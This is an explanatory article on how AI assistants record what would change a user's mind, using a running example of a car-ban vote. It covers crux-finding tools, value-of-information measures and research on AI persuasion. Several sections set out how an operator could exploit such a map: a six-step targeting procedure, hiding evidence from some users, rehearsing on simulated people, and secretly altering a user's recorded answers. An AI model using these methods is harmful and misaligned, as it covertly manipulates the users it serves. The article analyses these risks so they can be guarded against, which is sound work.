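# When AI assistants map what would change a user's mind: the risk of targeted persuasion and the safeguards against it

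## What is a crux, and what does an assistant's record of a user's beliefs contain?

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that converses in ordinary language. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. An assistant can ask people what they believe, why they believe it and what would change their minds, and keep the answers. This can help people think, but it can also give whoever controls the assistant a guide to persuading them. Philosophers, political scientists and AI researchers have each worked on parts of this problem, and they sometimes use the same word to mean different things.

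Suppose a town council proposes to ban cars from the town centre, and a resident who leans against the ban discusses it with an assistant. When the assistant asks for her reasons, she says that the shops would lose customers and that the buses are unreliable. The assistant asks whether she would support the ban if the buses ran on time, and she says no, not if the shops still suffered. It then asks whether she would support it if the shops kept their trade, and she says she would probably vote for it even if the buses still ran late.

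### Cruxes and supporting reasons

Her belief about the shops is a crux, meaning that if she changed it, her conclusion or her confidence in it would change substantially. Her complaint about the buses is sincere but only a supporting reason, because fixing the buses would not change her conclusion. The two would look alike on a plain list of her reasons, so the follow-up questions were needed to tell them apart.

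The idea comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, an organization that teaches reasoning techniques in workshops. Duncan Sabien's *Double Crux*, in the center's handbook, says that any given belief probably has at least one crux underneath it. Sabien gives the example of someone who favours school dress codes because they reduce distraction and soften social divisions. Clear evidence that dress codes do neither might lead that person to drop the belief or to discover other, unstated reasons for it. Either way, the conversation has moved from "should schools have dress codes?" to "do dress codes affect student focus?", which research might answer.

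Cruxes come in degrees. Changing one might lower a person's confidence in a conclusion from 90% to 60%, or all the way to 10%. On hard questions, many people weigh several considerations, none of which would change their mind alone. Someone might oppose the car ban for six reasons and drop their opposition only if four of them proved wrong.

A double crux is a crux shared by two people who disagree, so that settling it would change at least one person's mind. Suppose the resident's neighbour favours the ban because he expects it to bring shoppers in, and would turn against it if trade fell. The two disagree about how the ban would affect trade, and each would change their view of the ban if they turned out to be wrong about that. In Sabien's procedure, the pair narrow the disagreement to specific cases, look for cruxes separately or together, imagine the crux settled each way to check whether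 their views would follow, and repeat. They succeed when they agree that the town should have the ban if the shops would keep their trade and not otherwise, even if they still disagree about whether the shops would. Sabien calls the account preliminary and notes that the technique had not yet been formally studied.

The same handbook chapter explains why a person might keep a crux private. Sabien observes that people who argue to win have an incentive to hide how their beliefs fit together, because an opponent who knows the structure knows which beliefs to attack. They may hide the true crux in a list of eleven supporting points so that the other side wastes its effort on the rest. Double crux asks both people to give up this defence at the same time, but the resident who tells an assistant her crux gives it up alone. She cannot see the assistant's instructions, and she may know little about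 its operator, the business or other party that deploys it to users.

### What a belief map holds

A belief map is an assistant's explicit record of what a user believes, how strongly, for what reasons, and what would change their mind. A fairly full one for the resident might look like this:

| Part of the map | Entry for the resident |
|---|---|
| Claim | The town should not ban cars from its centre |
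| Confidence | Leans this way, not settled |
| Reasons | Shops would lose customers; buses are unreliable |
| Crux | Whether the shops would keep their trade |
| Links between claims | Steady trade would weaken her opposition a great deal; better buses would hardly weaken it |
| Values | Cares more about independent shops than about quiet streets |
| Trusted sources | Shopkeepers she knows; doubts the council's surveys |

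Researchers have built several of these parts for other purposes. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulated people whose opinions are stored in a graph outside the language model. Each proposition has two opposing stances, each with a probability. The language model interprets what the simulated person hears, but only a Bayesian rule, a formula for revising probabilities based on evidence, can change the numbers, so a researcher can check every change. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) deals with the links between beliefs. Its prompts instruct a model to play a resident in a wildfire evacuation, compare two beliefs, and return a number that is between 0 and 1 if the beliefs weaken each other and above 1 if they strengthen each other. A real resident, unlike a simulated one, can object to a wrong entry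 if she gets to see it.

An assistant can fill in such a map most directly through belief elicitation, which means asking questions to draw out a person's beliefs, reasons and cruxes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used a simple form of it in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement and explained their view in a text box, and for some of them the researchers added both answers to the chatbot's prompt. These answers form part of a belief map. They give a claim, how strongly the participant agrees with it and some reasons, without marking any crux.

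An assistant can also infer beliefs from ordinary conversation. The system in *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) keeps a list of plain-language guesses about what the user needs. After each of the user's replies, it scores every guess by how probable the reply would be if that guess were true, using the average log-probability of the reply's tokens (the word fragments a model processes). It then converts the scores into probabilities over the guesses. If even the best guess fits poorly, the system treats the list as incomplete. This kind of inference can take little compute. In *BEDA* (2025), a paper on strategic dialogue, a simple encoder smaller than a language model was enough to capture beliefs from conversations.

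Models form estimates of their users even when nobody asks them to keep a record. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) presents a method for reading these estimates out of a model's internal state as a short list of numbers, and for altering them. Altering the model's estimate of the user's intent changed whether it refused the same harmful request. Unlike a belief map, an internal estimate is not something the user can open and correct, but it can still affect what the assistant tells her, and it may be wrong.

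An assistant that saves notes across sessions can connect the resident's remark about her brother's café in March with her question about parking charges in June, and infer something close to her crux without asking for it. Saved notes also become outdated, for example if she changed her mind in May.

A belief map differs from a demographic profile, which records what sort of person someone is. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) gives an example of a rich profile. It prompted a model to predict how far a conversation would shift a person's belief, and one version of the prompt included the person's age, gender, ethnicity, nationality and education, along with scores for personality, moral concerns and values. A persuader can use such data to guess what people like the resident tend to think, but her belief map records what she herself thinks. Two shopkeepers of the same age and party may have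 quite different cruxes.

In practice the two kinds of data overlap. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of their models nine items of "demographic and political information" as well as participants' attitudes and written reasons. Two of the nine, how confident participants were in their attitude and how important they found the issue, would fit just as well in a belief map. Both kinds of data allow personalization, which means changing what an AI says according to information about the particular user. A result about personalization is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which data the AI had.

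### Persuasion, manipulation and steering

Experimenters use "persuasion" broadly, for changing someone's beliefs or choices by communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Philosophers often reserve the word for the fair kind. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) describe persuasion as an open appeal to people's capacity for conscious choice, with arguments or incentives they can weigh. Coercion, in their account, removes every acceptable option but one, and its victims know it. Manipulation is hidden influence that affects people's decisions without their awareness, typically through some weakness in how they decide, and so takes away part of their authorship of the choice. Their second article that year, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, includes the exploitation of weaknesses in its definition of online manipulation.

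One example from Susser and colleagues is close to the assistant's case. A woman who loves martinis agrees that she should not drink tonight. Her friends know that she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she stays sober. The articles may be entirely accurate, and the decision is good by her own standards. Susser and colleagues still call this manipulation because the friends hid what they were doing.

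Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, gives a different account of what makes manipulation wrong. To manipulate someone, on this account, is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and a pattern of attention if it dwells on what matters less. The martini case is difficult for this view because the friends push toward a better decision. The hidden-influence view has difficulty with nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) points out are hard to miss and commonly called manipulative. Susser and colleagues answer that anyone who sees the pressure and yields has either been coerced or simply acted on bad reasons, but this will not convince everyone who has been guilt-tripped.

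A definition that covers both sorts of case is more useful for judging an assistant, so manipulation here means influence that works by hiding its purpose, deceiving, or exploiting weaknesses instead of giving reasons the person can inspect. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a work on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, defines manipulation in nearly the same way.

AI adds a further difficulty, because perhaps no human meant to manipulate anyone. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyses manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raised its reward in training. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective, whether or not it is conscious. Covertness is the degree to which the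 person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them, and harm depends on whether they would have been better off without the influence.

None of these is easy to establish. A system may have an incentive and never act on it, and researchers have no agreed test for intent. A user may know that she is talking to an AI but know nothing about its training or instructions. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any general rule could settle which of these she must know for the influence not to be covert. Judging harm requires deciding how her opinions would have developed without the AI's influence, and on political questions that decision is itself political.

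Steering is choosing what to tell a user so that they reach a conclusion someone else selected in advance. It can be done without saying anything false. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person who does not want a friend to board a plane mentions real, recent plane crashes.

Suppose a group campaigning for the car ban operates the resident's assistant, and her map lists the shops' trade as her crux. The assistant tells her about towns where takings rose after a ban and leaves out the towns where they fell. It doesn't mention the buses, since nothing about them would change her mind. If a motorists' association operated the assistant, she would hear about the other towns instead, and in both cases everything she heard would be true. One possible test for steering is whether the assistant would have selected different facts if it had been assigned a different conclusion. An assistant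 that was helping her think would look for both sets of towns and ask which of them resemble hers.

Whether this also counts as manipulation depends partly on what she knows. If the campaign group announces its purpose at the start, its influence is not hidden, and most of Susser and colleagues' objection no longer applies. Noggle's objection may still apply, because evidence that leaves out some towns is one-sided and can still give her a false belief about what car bans do to shops.

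### How experiments measure a change of mind

Experiments on AI persuasion usually report an attitude shift, which is the change, in points, in a person's agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants read a policy, answered three questions about it with sliders, held a conversation, and then answered the questions again. The average score rose from 50.1 to 60.7.

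That rise of nearly 11 points does not by itself measure persuasion. People may answer differently the second time because they have thought about the question again, or because they have guessed what the researchers hope to see. Hence the control group. In their 2026 experiments Hackenburg and colleagues gave some participants a chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic and compared them with participants whose partner had tried to persuade them:

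effect = average score after a persuasive chat − average score after a neutral chat

The researchers also adjust for where each person started. If people are randomly assigned to the two groups and the groups start out alike, a final score of 61 in the first and 52 in the second means an effect of 9 points, whatever their average starting score. In these experiments, elite competitive debaters moved people by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

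An average change of ten points might mean that everyone softened slightly or that a few people reversed their view. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also counted reversals. Of the people who at first opposed the stance put to them, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. The average also doesn't measure whether the persuasion was fair. In the same experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasive impact.

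The score also doesn't show whether knowing a person's crux made the AI more persuasive. Researchers would have to compare an AI that knows the crux with the same AI without it, and the result is hard to predict. An AI that knows the resident's crux can focus its arguments there, but one that presents many facts about shops, buses, air quality and parking may address the crux without knowing that it is one. The first question is therefore whether eliciting people's cruxes gives an AI a means of persuading them that it would otherwise lack. If it does, the next question is what would prevent the AI or its operator from using it.

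## How do AI tools find out what would change someone's mind, and does it help the user?

An assistant that knows the resident's crux can save her a lot of reading. It can leave out the bus timetables, find towns like hers that have banned cars, and tell her what happened to their shops. It can also notice when her answers don't fit together. If she says that only the shops matter but still opposes a ban with full compensation for shopkeepers, she probably has a further reason she hasn't put into words, and she may well want to know what it is before she votes.

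People seem to spend a lot of time arguing about things that would not change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the answers to several commonly debated questions would hardly change the view of the typical participant on either side. These questions included whether AI would speed up US economic growth by 2030 and whether the government would require tests of AI models before release.

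Careful questioning can apparently do better. For *Conditional trees*, another of its projects, the institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (people with exceptional records of prediction) and collected 75 questions whose answers would substantially change their views on AI risk. Eight superforecasters then made the forecasts used to score how informative each question was. On average, the questions resolving in 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Eight forecasters is a small sample, though the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.025).

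### What four tools ask, keep and show

The Double Crux Bot, which runs on a GPT model, takes two people through the double crux procedure in the group-chat services Slack or Discord. One of them types a command with both their names, and the bot helps them explain their reasoning and look for a crux they share. In an example from *Announcing the Double Crux Bot*, two co-workers disagree about adopting a code of conduct. One thinks a badly enforced code could backfire, and the other thinks even an unenforced one would improve the office culture. Their double crux may be whether such codes need enforcement. Once they have found the crux, the bot leaves the solution to them.

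The developers warn that the bot is less useful when people have conflicting interests or differ over personal ethics and values. One reader objected that the code-of-conduct example seemed to contradict this warning, and the developers replied that the example assumes both co-workers want a better workplace. The announcement links to a privacy policy but does not itself describe what the bot stores, and it reports no user study. The developers shut down the hosted version in May 2025, but the code is still public.

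CONSIDER, a prototype from the University of Oxford, deals with the moral disagreements that the Double Crux Bot handles badly. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in five stages. The user picks a topic, such as abortion or immigration, and narrows it to something concrete. An AI agent then asks for her core belief in her own words, the values or reasons behind it, and how strongly she holds it. The agent writes a summary for her to confirm or amend, and the system saves the result.

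In the third stage, another agent uses the summary to write a profile of a realistic opponent, with values, specific claims and a main reason for rejecting her view. The profile stays fixed so that the opponent doesn't drift towards her view. A further agent then argues from the profile and tries to work out whether the two sides disagree about facts or about values. Finally, other models analyse the transcript and show her where the two sides agreed, disagreed or might agree, how far she acknowledged uncertainty, and how prominent concerns such as autonomy and fairness were.

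The saved summary contains the claim, the reasons and the confidence, which make up most of a belief map, but the agent's three questions do not cover what would change her mind. CONSIDER also cannot search for evidence, so it cannot help her check a fact that the disagreement depends on. Sixteen experts tried and discussed the prototype at a seminar in February 2026, and Hohnen-Ford and colleagues drew their list of risks from that discussion. One risk is that regular users may adopt the system's wording of their values in place of their own. Another is that hearing the opposing case may harden their views. Nobody has yet tested how CONSIDER affects its users.

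*ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) maps a whole conversation between one user and several language models. The user proposes a topic, one model moderates, and two others put forward and criticize ideas. The user gets a turn at least once every three turns. A fourth model doesn't take part in the discussion but fills a side panel with a summary, points of agreement, open questions, and an argument map that lists each claim with its supporting premises. The map doesn't mark which claims are the user's, and it doesn't record how confident she is or what would change her mind.

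Twelve people recruited through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants, tried ARGSBASE on topics of their choice and filled in a feedback form. All twelve agreed it helped them consider multiple perspectives, and eleven said they would like to use such a system again. The study had no comparison group and relied on participants' own ratings, so it cannot show whether they reasoned better than they would have with an ordinary chatbot. One participant noticed that the models sometimes seemed too closely aligned with the user's views, which is a serious fault in a tool for considering other perspectives.

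*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system for finding common ground in a group. Each member writes an opinion on a question, and a language model drafts several possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system puts forward those with the broadest predicted support. The members then criticize the leading statement, and the system revises it. The experiments had 5,734 participants in total. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and members' positions moved closer together.

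This evidence is much better than the evidence for the other three tools, but it concerns agreement and doesn't show that anyone came to understand their own view better. Writing about chatbots meant to reduce polarization, Hohnen-Ford and colleagues point out that someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale may have reconsidered, grown tired of the conversation, or deferred to the AI. A model that can predict which wording each member will accept could also help someone write a statement for a conclusion they had already chosen.

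### How much a crux matters

Of these tools, only the Double Crux Bot looks specifically for cruxes, and it has no way of measuring whether one crux matters more than another. Forecasting researchers do have a measure, called the value of information (VOI). It is the amount by which a person can expect the answer to one question to reduce their uncertainty about another. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, write it as follows:

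VOI = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x)

Here p is the person's current confidence in the conclusion, and q is the probability they give to the crux being true. Their confidence would become p₁ if they learned the crux was true and p₀ if they learned it was false. H measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 when someone is certain either way to 1 when they are at 50%. The formula is the person's current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty they would have after learning whether the crux is true.

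Suppose the resident is 30% confident that the car ban would be good for the town, which gives her 0.88 bits of uncertainty. Her answers about the shops and the buses might look like this:

| Question | Chance of yes | Confidence in the ban if yes | Confidence in the ban if no | VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the shops keep their trade? | 40% | 60% | 10% | 0.21 bits |
| Will the buses run on time? | 50% | 32% | 28% | 0.001 bits |

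She can expect the answer about the shops to remove about a quarter of her uncertainty, and the answer about the buses to remove almost none. An assistant can also use these numbers to check her consistency, because her present confidence has to equal the average of her two possible later confidence levels, weighted by their chances (p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀). If she said that she would stay at 30% even if the shops lost their trade, her answers would imply 42% confidence today. The assistant could point this out and ask which answer she wants to change.

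Rosenberg and colleagues used an equivalent formula in their study of AI risk. Over eight weeks in 2023, the researchers and 22 participants, eleven sceptical of the risk and eleven concerned about it, came up with about 250 possible cruxes. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated how likely the crux was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers calculated the remaining number in the formula. In an example from *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's code and data for the study, a sceptic called Eve puts the risk of catastrophe at 3% and would keep it there even if AI came to play a large part in deadly and expensive cyberattacks, so that question has a VOI of zero for her.

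Even the good cruxes were much less informative than knowing for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that the best question for the typical concerned participant was about 5% as informative, and the best for the typical sceptic about 10%. One reason is that the questions resolved by 2030, while the catastrophe could come at any time until 2100. Some of the most informative questions were about other people's views. Sceptics would learn a lot from finding that superforecasters had become more worried, and concerned participants from finding that leading safety researchers had become less so. A belief map that left out whom a person trusts would miss cruxes like these.

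A second measure, the value of discrimination, rates double cruxes by comparing how far apart two people are now with how far apart they can expect to be once they know the answer. One of the best questions was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives a reason not to expect much more from any single question. If one question could settle most of a large disagreement, the two people would probably disagree less already.

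Over the eight weeks, the typical concerned participant moved from 25% to 20% and the typical sceptic from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many did not credit the arguments they had heard for any change in their views. Both groups could summarize each other's arguments well. Looking for cruxes may have helped them understand the disagreement, but the study had no comparison group that argued in the ordinary way.

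VOI also depends on how likely the person thinks the crux is. A series of escalating AI disasters would raise the typical sceptic's estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1.3%, but sceptics gave such disasters only a 0.25% chance, so the question had almost no VOI for them. Weighting by likelihood suits someone deciding what to find out next. A persuader, however, wants to make the person believe the crux, however unlikely they think it now, and so would look for the largest gap between p₁ and p. The persuader might also link many such estimates into a Bayesian network of the person's beliefs.

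### Whether people's stated cruxes are the real ones

All these numbers are people's predictions about themselves. Participants in the AI risk study said how they would react to events by 2030, so nobody can fully check their predictions until then.

There are good reasons to doubt that people can accurately report what influences their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

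Research on choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's own choice has changed, suggests that people often know no more about why they hold their political and moral views than about why they chose one pair of stockings over another. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey on moral questions and used a magic trick to reverse two of their answers. When discussing their answers afterwards, 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. CONSIDER relies on users to catch mistakes in its summary of their position, and this result suggests that they will miss some.

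People may also misjudge how much a fact matters to them, even when they are right about the fact itself. Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood (2020), in *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, showed Americans corrections of false claims that Donald Trump made during the 2016 presidential campaign. The corrections made people's factual beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on how favourably they viewed him. This shows that a fact can be prominent in an argument without being a crux. It doesn't prove that people misreport their cruxes, because nobody had asked the supporters whether their opinion of Trump depended on those claims. A direct test would ask people for their cruxes, correct one, and see whether they changed their minds as much as they had predicted.

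Stated reasons still have some use. In the experiments where conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, the AI began with reasons that participants had given in their own words.

An assistant could also suggest cruxes itself, but models have not been especially good at this. In CruxBench, eight models proposed questions that might bear on 293 events traded on a prediction market, where prices reflect the probabilities traders give to each event. Dai and colleagues measured how far the price moved when each question resolved. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for moments picked at random. Five of the eight did not clearly beat the random baseline. Scores rose with general capability (a correlation of 0.90), so newer models may do considerably better.

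The exact wording of a question mattered a great deal. For a market on whether anyone would return the jewels stolen from the Louvre, one model asked whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another asked whether they would arrest and charge one. The arrest moved the market by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later and moved it by only 0.002 bits, because traders had largely taken the news into account by then. A belief map that recorded both questions as "progress in the investigation" would lose this difference.

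Models also have trouble naming the cruxes of their own conclusions. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast the same event many times, then compared the forecasts in pairs to find the factual questions they disagreed on. The cruxes the models had named in advance matched these questions less often than when the two lists were randomly reshuffled. Before a basketball game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, a model named free throws as a possible crux, but its forecasts disagreed over whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Many of the forecasts came from small models, and the result is not direct evidence about people. Still, if the resident asks an assistant for a recommendation and then what it depends on, the answer may be wrong.

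It would help the resident to treat her map as guesses she can test. If new figures convince her that the shops would be fine and she still opposes the ban, then the shops were not her crux, and the assistant should correct the map instead of pressing her to change her vote. It could also ask her the same question in different words a week later. It should sometimes show her evidence on matters she has called unimportant, because if it never mentions the buses again, it will not find out if it was wrong about them.

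The same errors do less damage to a persuader who relies on the map. If evidence about the shops doesn't move the resident, the persuader can try the buses next, and a campaign that talks to thousands of people only needs their stated cruxes to be right often enough. An operator could also persuade people by altering the map itself. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg et al., 2018) describes an experiment that secretly altered some of the answers 140 people had just given about their political opinions. Participants corrected only about half of the alterations, and their attitudes were still shifted a week later, especially if they had explained the altered answer. An operator that changed the resident's entry from "leans against the ban" to "undecided", and then asked her to explain why, might move her without giving her any evidence.

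## How could a record of someone's cruxes be used to persuade them?

If the group campaigning for the car ban operates the resident's assistant, it can use her belief map to find the belief that her conclusion depends on most, and argue about that one. The procedure has six steps:

1. **Elicit.** The assistant asks what she thinks of the ban, why, and what would change her mind.
2. **Represent.** It stores her answers as linked beliefs, with a probability for each and a rule for how her conclusion depends on them.
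3. **Compute.** It changes each belief in the record and works out how far her conclusion would move.
4. **Choose.** It looks for evidence about the belief that moves her conclusion most, and keeps what favours the ban.
5. **Deliver.** It gives her that evidence in conversation.
6. **Update.** It revises the record to fit her reply and computes again.

An assistant helping her think could follow the same steps, except that in the fourth step it would keep the evidence on both sides. The MindGames experiments test whether models ask before they argue, and they don't always, but this example assumes for now that the assistant has asked and she has answered.

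### Which belief to argue about

After several conversations, the resident's map contains two beliefs that bear on the ban. She thinks there is a 70% chance that the shops would lose trade and a 50% chance that the air would get cleaner, and she treats the two as independent. The map also gives her support for the ban, from 0 to 1, in each of the four possible cases:

| Shops lose trade? | Air gets cleaner? | Probability | Support for the ban |
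|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| No | No | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| Yes | No | 0.35 | 0.1 |

Her support today is the average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities, which is 0.40. Suppose that one good argument can shift any of her beliefs by 0.4. The assistant can then compare the arguments before making any of them:

| Argument about | Change in belief | Support afterwards |
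|---|---|---|
| The shops | Chance of lost trade falls from 0.7 to 0.3 | 0.60 |
| The air | Chance of cleaner air rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.52 |
| The buses | Any change of 0.4 | 0.40 |
| The shops and the air | Both of the changes above | 0.72 |

The effects simply add up in this map, so a single formula gives the same results:

support = 0.6 − 0.5 × P(shops lose trade) + 0.3 × P(air gets cleaner)

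Her support depends more on the shops (0.5) than on the air (0.3), and not at all on the buses. But a persuader also has to consider how much each belief will change. If the evidence about shops is weak and lowers her estimate by only 0.2, her support reaches 0.50, and the campaign would do better to talk about the air. The list of sources she trusts helps a persuader judge which evidence would change her beliefs. She doubts the council's surveys, so a survey showing healthy takings might have little effect on her, while hearing the same from a shopkeeper she knows might have more.

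The map's value depends on how many arguments the campaign can make. If it can make only one, a persuader with the map would bring her to 0.60, while one who picked at random among shops, air and buses would bring her to 0.51 on average. If there were ten possible arguments and only the same two mattered to her, a random pick would bring her to 0.43 on average. A persuader who can make every argument gets her to 0.72 with or without the map.

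Choosing arguments at random is a low standard for comparison, since anyone campaigning for a car ban could guess without the map that people worry about shops. A chatbot also has room for many arguments, and experiments have found that conversations with a lot of information are persuasive. The map should therefore help most with short messages, such as a notification or a single reply.

Making every argument can also backfire when there is a third option. Suppose the council is considering a weekend-only ban, and a study of another town found that such a ban cleaned the air on those days and left the shops' takings unchanged. The study might change the mind of a man who opposes the full ban because he doubts it would clean the air. But it might lead the resident to decide that the weekend ban is better because it carries less risk for the shops.

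If the campaign wants the full ban, showing everyone the study would lose her support, but never mentioning it would give up a good argument for persuading him. With maps of both people's cruxes, the campaign can show the study only to him. The maps are valuable even if the campaign has unlimited room for arguments, because they show which ones to leave out for each person.

### Rehearsing on a simulated person

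The resident's map is a small Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs whose probabilities change as evidence comes in. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) built simulated people around such networks and compared them with real people. Their framework, PersuasionTrace, records a person's agreement with a proposition before and after the conversation and after every message.

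In the human experiments, GPT-5 argued against each participant's view and was allowed to lie. Moore and colleagues took 84 participants who had discussed whether social media are making people stupid and sorted them into two clusters by how their ratings changed. The 44 in one cluster barely moved, ending 0.04 closer to the AI's side on a scale from 0 to 1. The 40 in the other ended 0.44 closer; most of their movement came early, and some of it then reversed. The clusters mainly reflect how far people moved overall, so they may not be two distinct kinds of person. Still, a persuader that checks a person's view after each message can tell whether an argument is working and when to try another.

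The simulated person goes through three stages for each message it receives. A language model first splits the message into separate claims, and scores each for how strongly it supports the persuader's side, which beliefs it concerns, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or authority. A fixed rule then updates the network. Finally, a language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs. For a claim that supports the persuader's side, the rule is:

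likelihood ratio = 1 + force × (2 × support − 1)

The support score runs from 0 to 1. Force combines the claim's relevance to the belief with its rhetorical strength, which depends on whether the simulated person responds to logic, emotion or authority. The rule multiplies the odds of the belief by the likelihood ratio, or divides them by a similar amount if the claim counts against the belief.

Suppose a claim about thriving shops has a force of 0.8 and a support score of 1, which gives a ratio of 1.8. The claim raises the resident's belief that the shops would keep their trade from 0.30 to 0.44, and her support for the ban from 0.40 to 0.47. Three such claims would raise her support to 0.61, about the level the earlier example assumed after a single good argument.

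Moore and colleagues also calculate which belief would move a conclusion most, though their aim is to measure how hard a simulated person is to persuade. They change the odds of each belief slightly and pick the one that moves the conclusion furthest in the desired direction. They then estimate the effort required by dividing the desired change by that effect. In about 13% of 2,700 starting states, no belief could move the conclusion in the desired direction or the effort exceeded a very high limit. Conclusions with probabilities already close to 0 or 1 were harder to move.

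A persuader could use such a simulation to rehearse. The campaign could load the resident's map into a simulated resident, try a hundred openings overnight, and use the best one on her the next day. She would not know that it had been selected this way. Simulated conversations are easy to produce in bulk. Moore and colleagues ran 7,290 of them to compare six persuaders on three kinds of simulated person.

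Rehearsal helps only if the simulated person reacts as the real one would, and ordinary language models told to play a person do this badly. One of the six persuaders only repeated that the proposition was true, or that it was false. It came second against an ordinary language model, first against a model whose prompt described the belief network, and last against the Bayesian simulation. A campaign that rehearsed on an ordinary model might therefore conclude that it should just repeat its claim.

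The Bayesian simulation also looked more human. A language model read the conversations and belief ratings and scored how human they seemed, from 0 to 100. The Bayesian simulation averaged 81.3, real people 80.0 and the ordinary language model 64.7. Describing the network in the prompt didn't help, as that version averaged 64.2.

This judge scores how human a conversation looks, not how well the simulation predicts what a particular person will do. To test prediction more directly, Moore and colleagues started each simulation from beliefs that real participants had reported, then compared the simulation's final beliefs with the participants' own. The average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian simulation and 0.145 for the other two. This difference is tiny, and the test covered only one proposition.

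The networks also describe topics more than individual people. Language models proposed the related beliefs and estimated the links between them, so a simulated resident built this way might care about the buses when the real resident does not. A map based on her own answers could correct this, but nobody has tested it. Moore and colleagues also leave open whether persuaders trained on simulated people would do well with real ones. They warn that accurate simulations could help people optimize manipulation as well as study it.

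*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models are more persuasive when they know about the person they are talking to. Ten models tried to persuade simulated clients in debates, counselling sessions and everyday requests, such as asking for a lift to the airport. Each client had a profile that included education, occupation, personality and speaking style. Giving the models this profile, along with an instruction to plan around it, raised their average persuasion score by 18%.

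Some of that gain may come from the planning. In debates, DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 4.81 out of 9 without a profile, 5.17 with a profile chosen to be as unlike the client as possible, and 5.87 with the right one. About a third of the improvement appeared even when the profile was wrong. Across all three scenarios, though, wrong profiles helped very little on average.

Han and colleagues also trained a small model to guess the profile from the conversation. When DeepSeek used these guesses, its average score over the three scenarios rose from 4.47 to 5.05, close to the 5.30 it reached with the true profile. A persuader may not need to ask many direct questions if it can learn enough from what people already say.

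The gains would probably be smaller with real people. A simulated client's profile distinguishes it from the others, so a persuader that reads it knows nearly everything distinctive about the client, whereas a real person has reasons that no profile contains. The same language model played the clients and judged the conversations, so it may have rewarded arguments that suited how it represents such a person. In a check with five human participants and 50 conversations, scores with real people and with their simulated versions were only moderately correlated (0.45 to 0.50). The profiles are also closer to demographic profiles than to belief maps, so the result doesn't show what a list of cruxes would add.

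### Persuading someone who knows the plan

Economists have studied a case that is harder for the persuader, in which the other person is rational and knows exactly what the persuader is doing. In the standard example, from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both initially think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge will convict if the chance is at least 50%. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for instance which tests to order, but must report the full result honestly.

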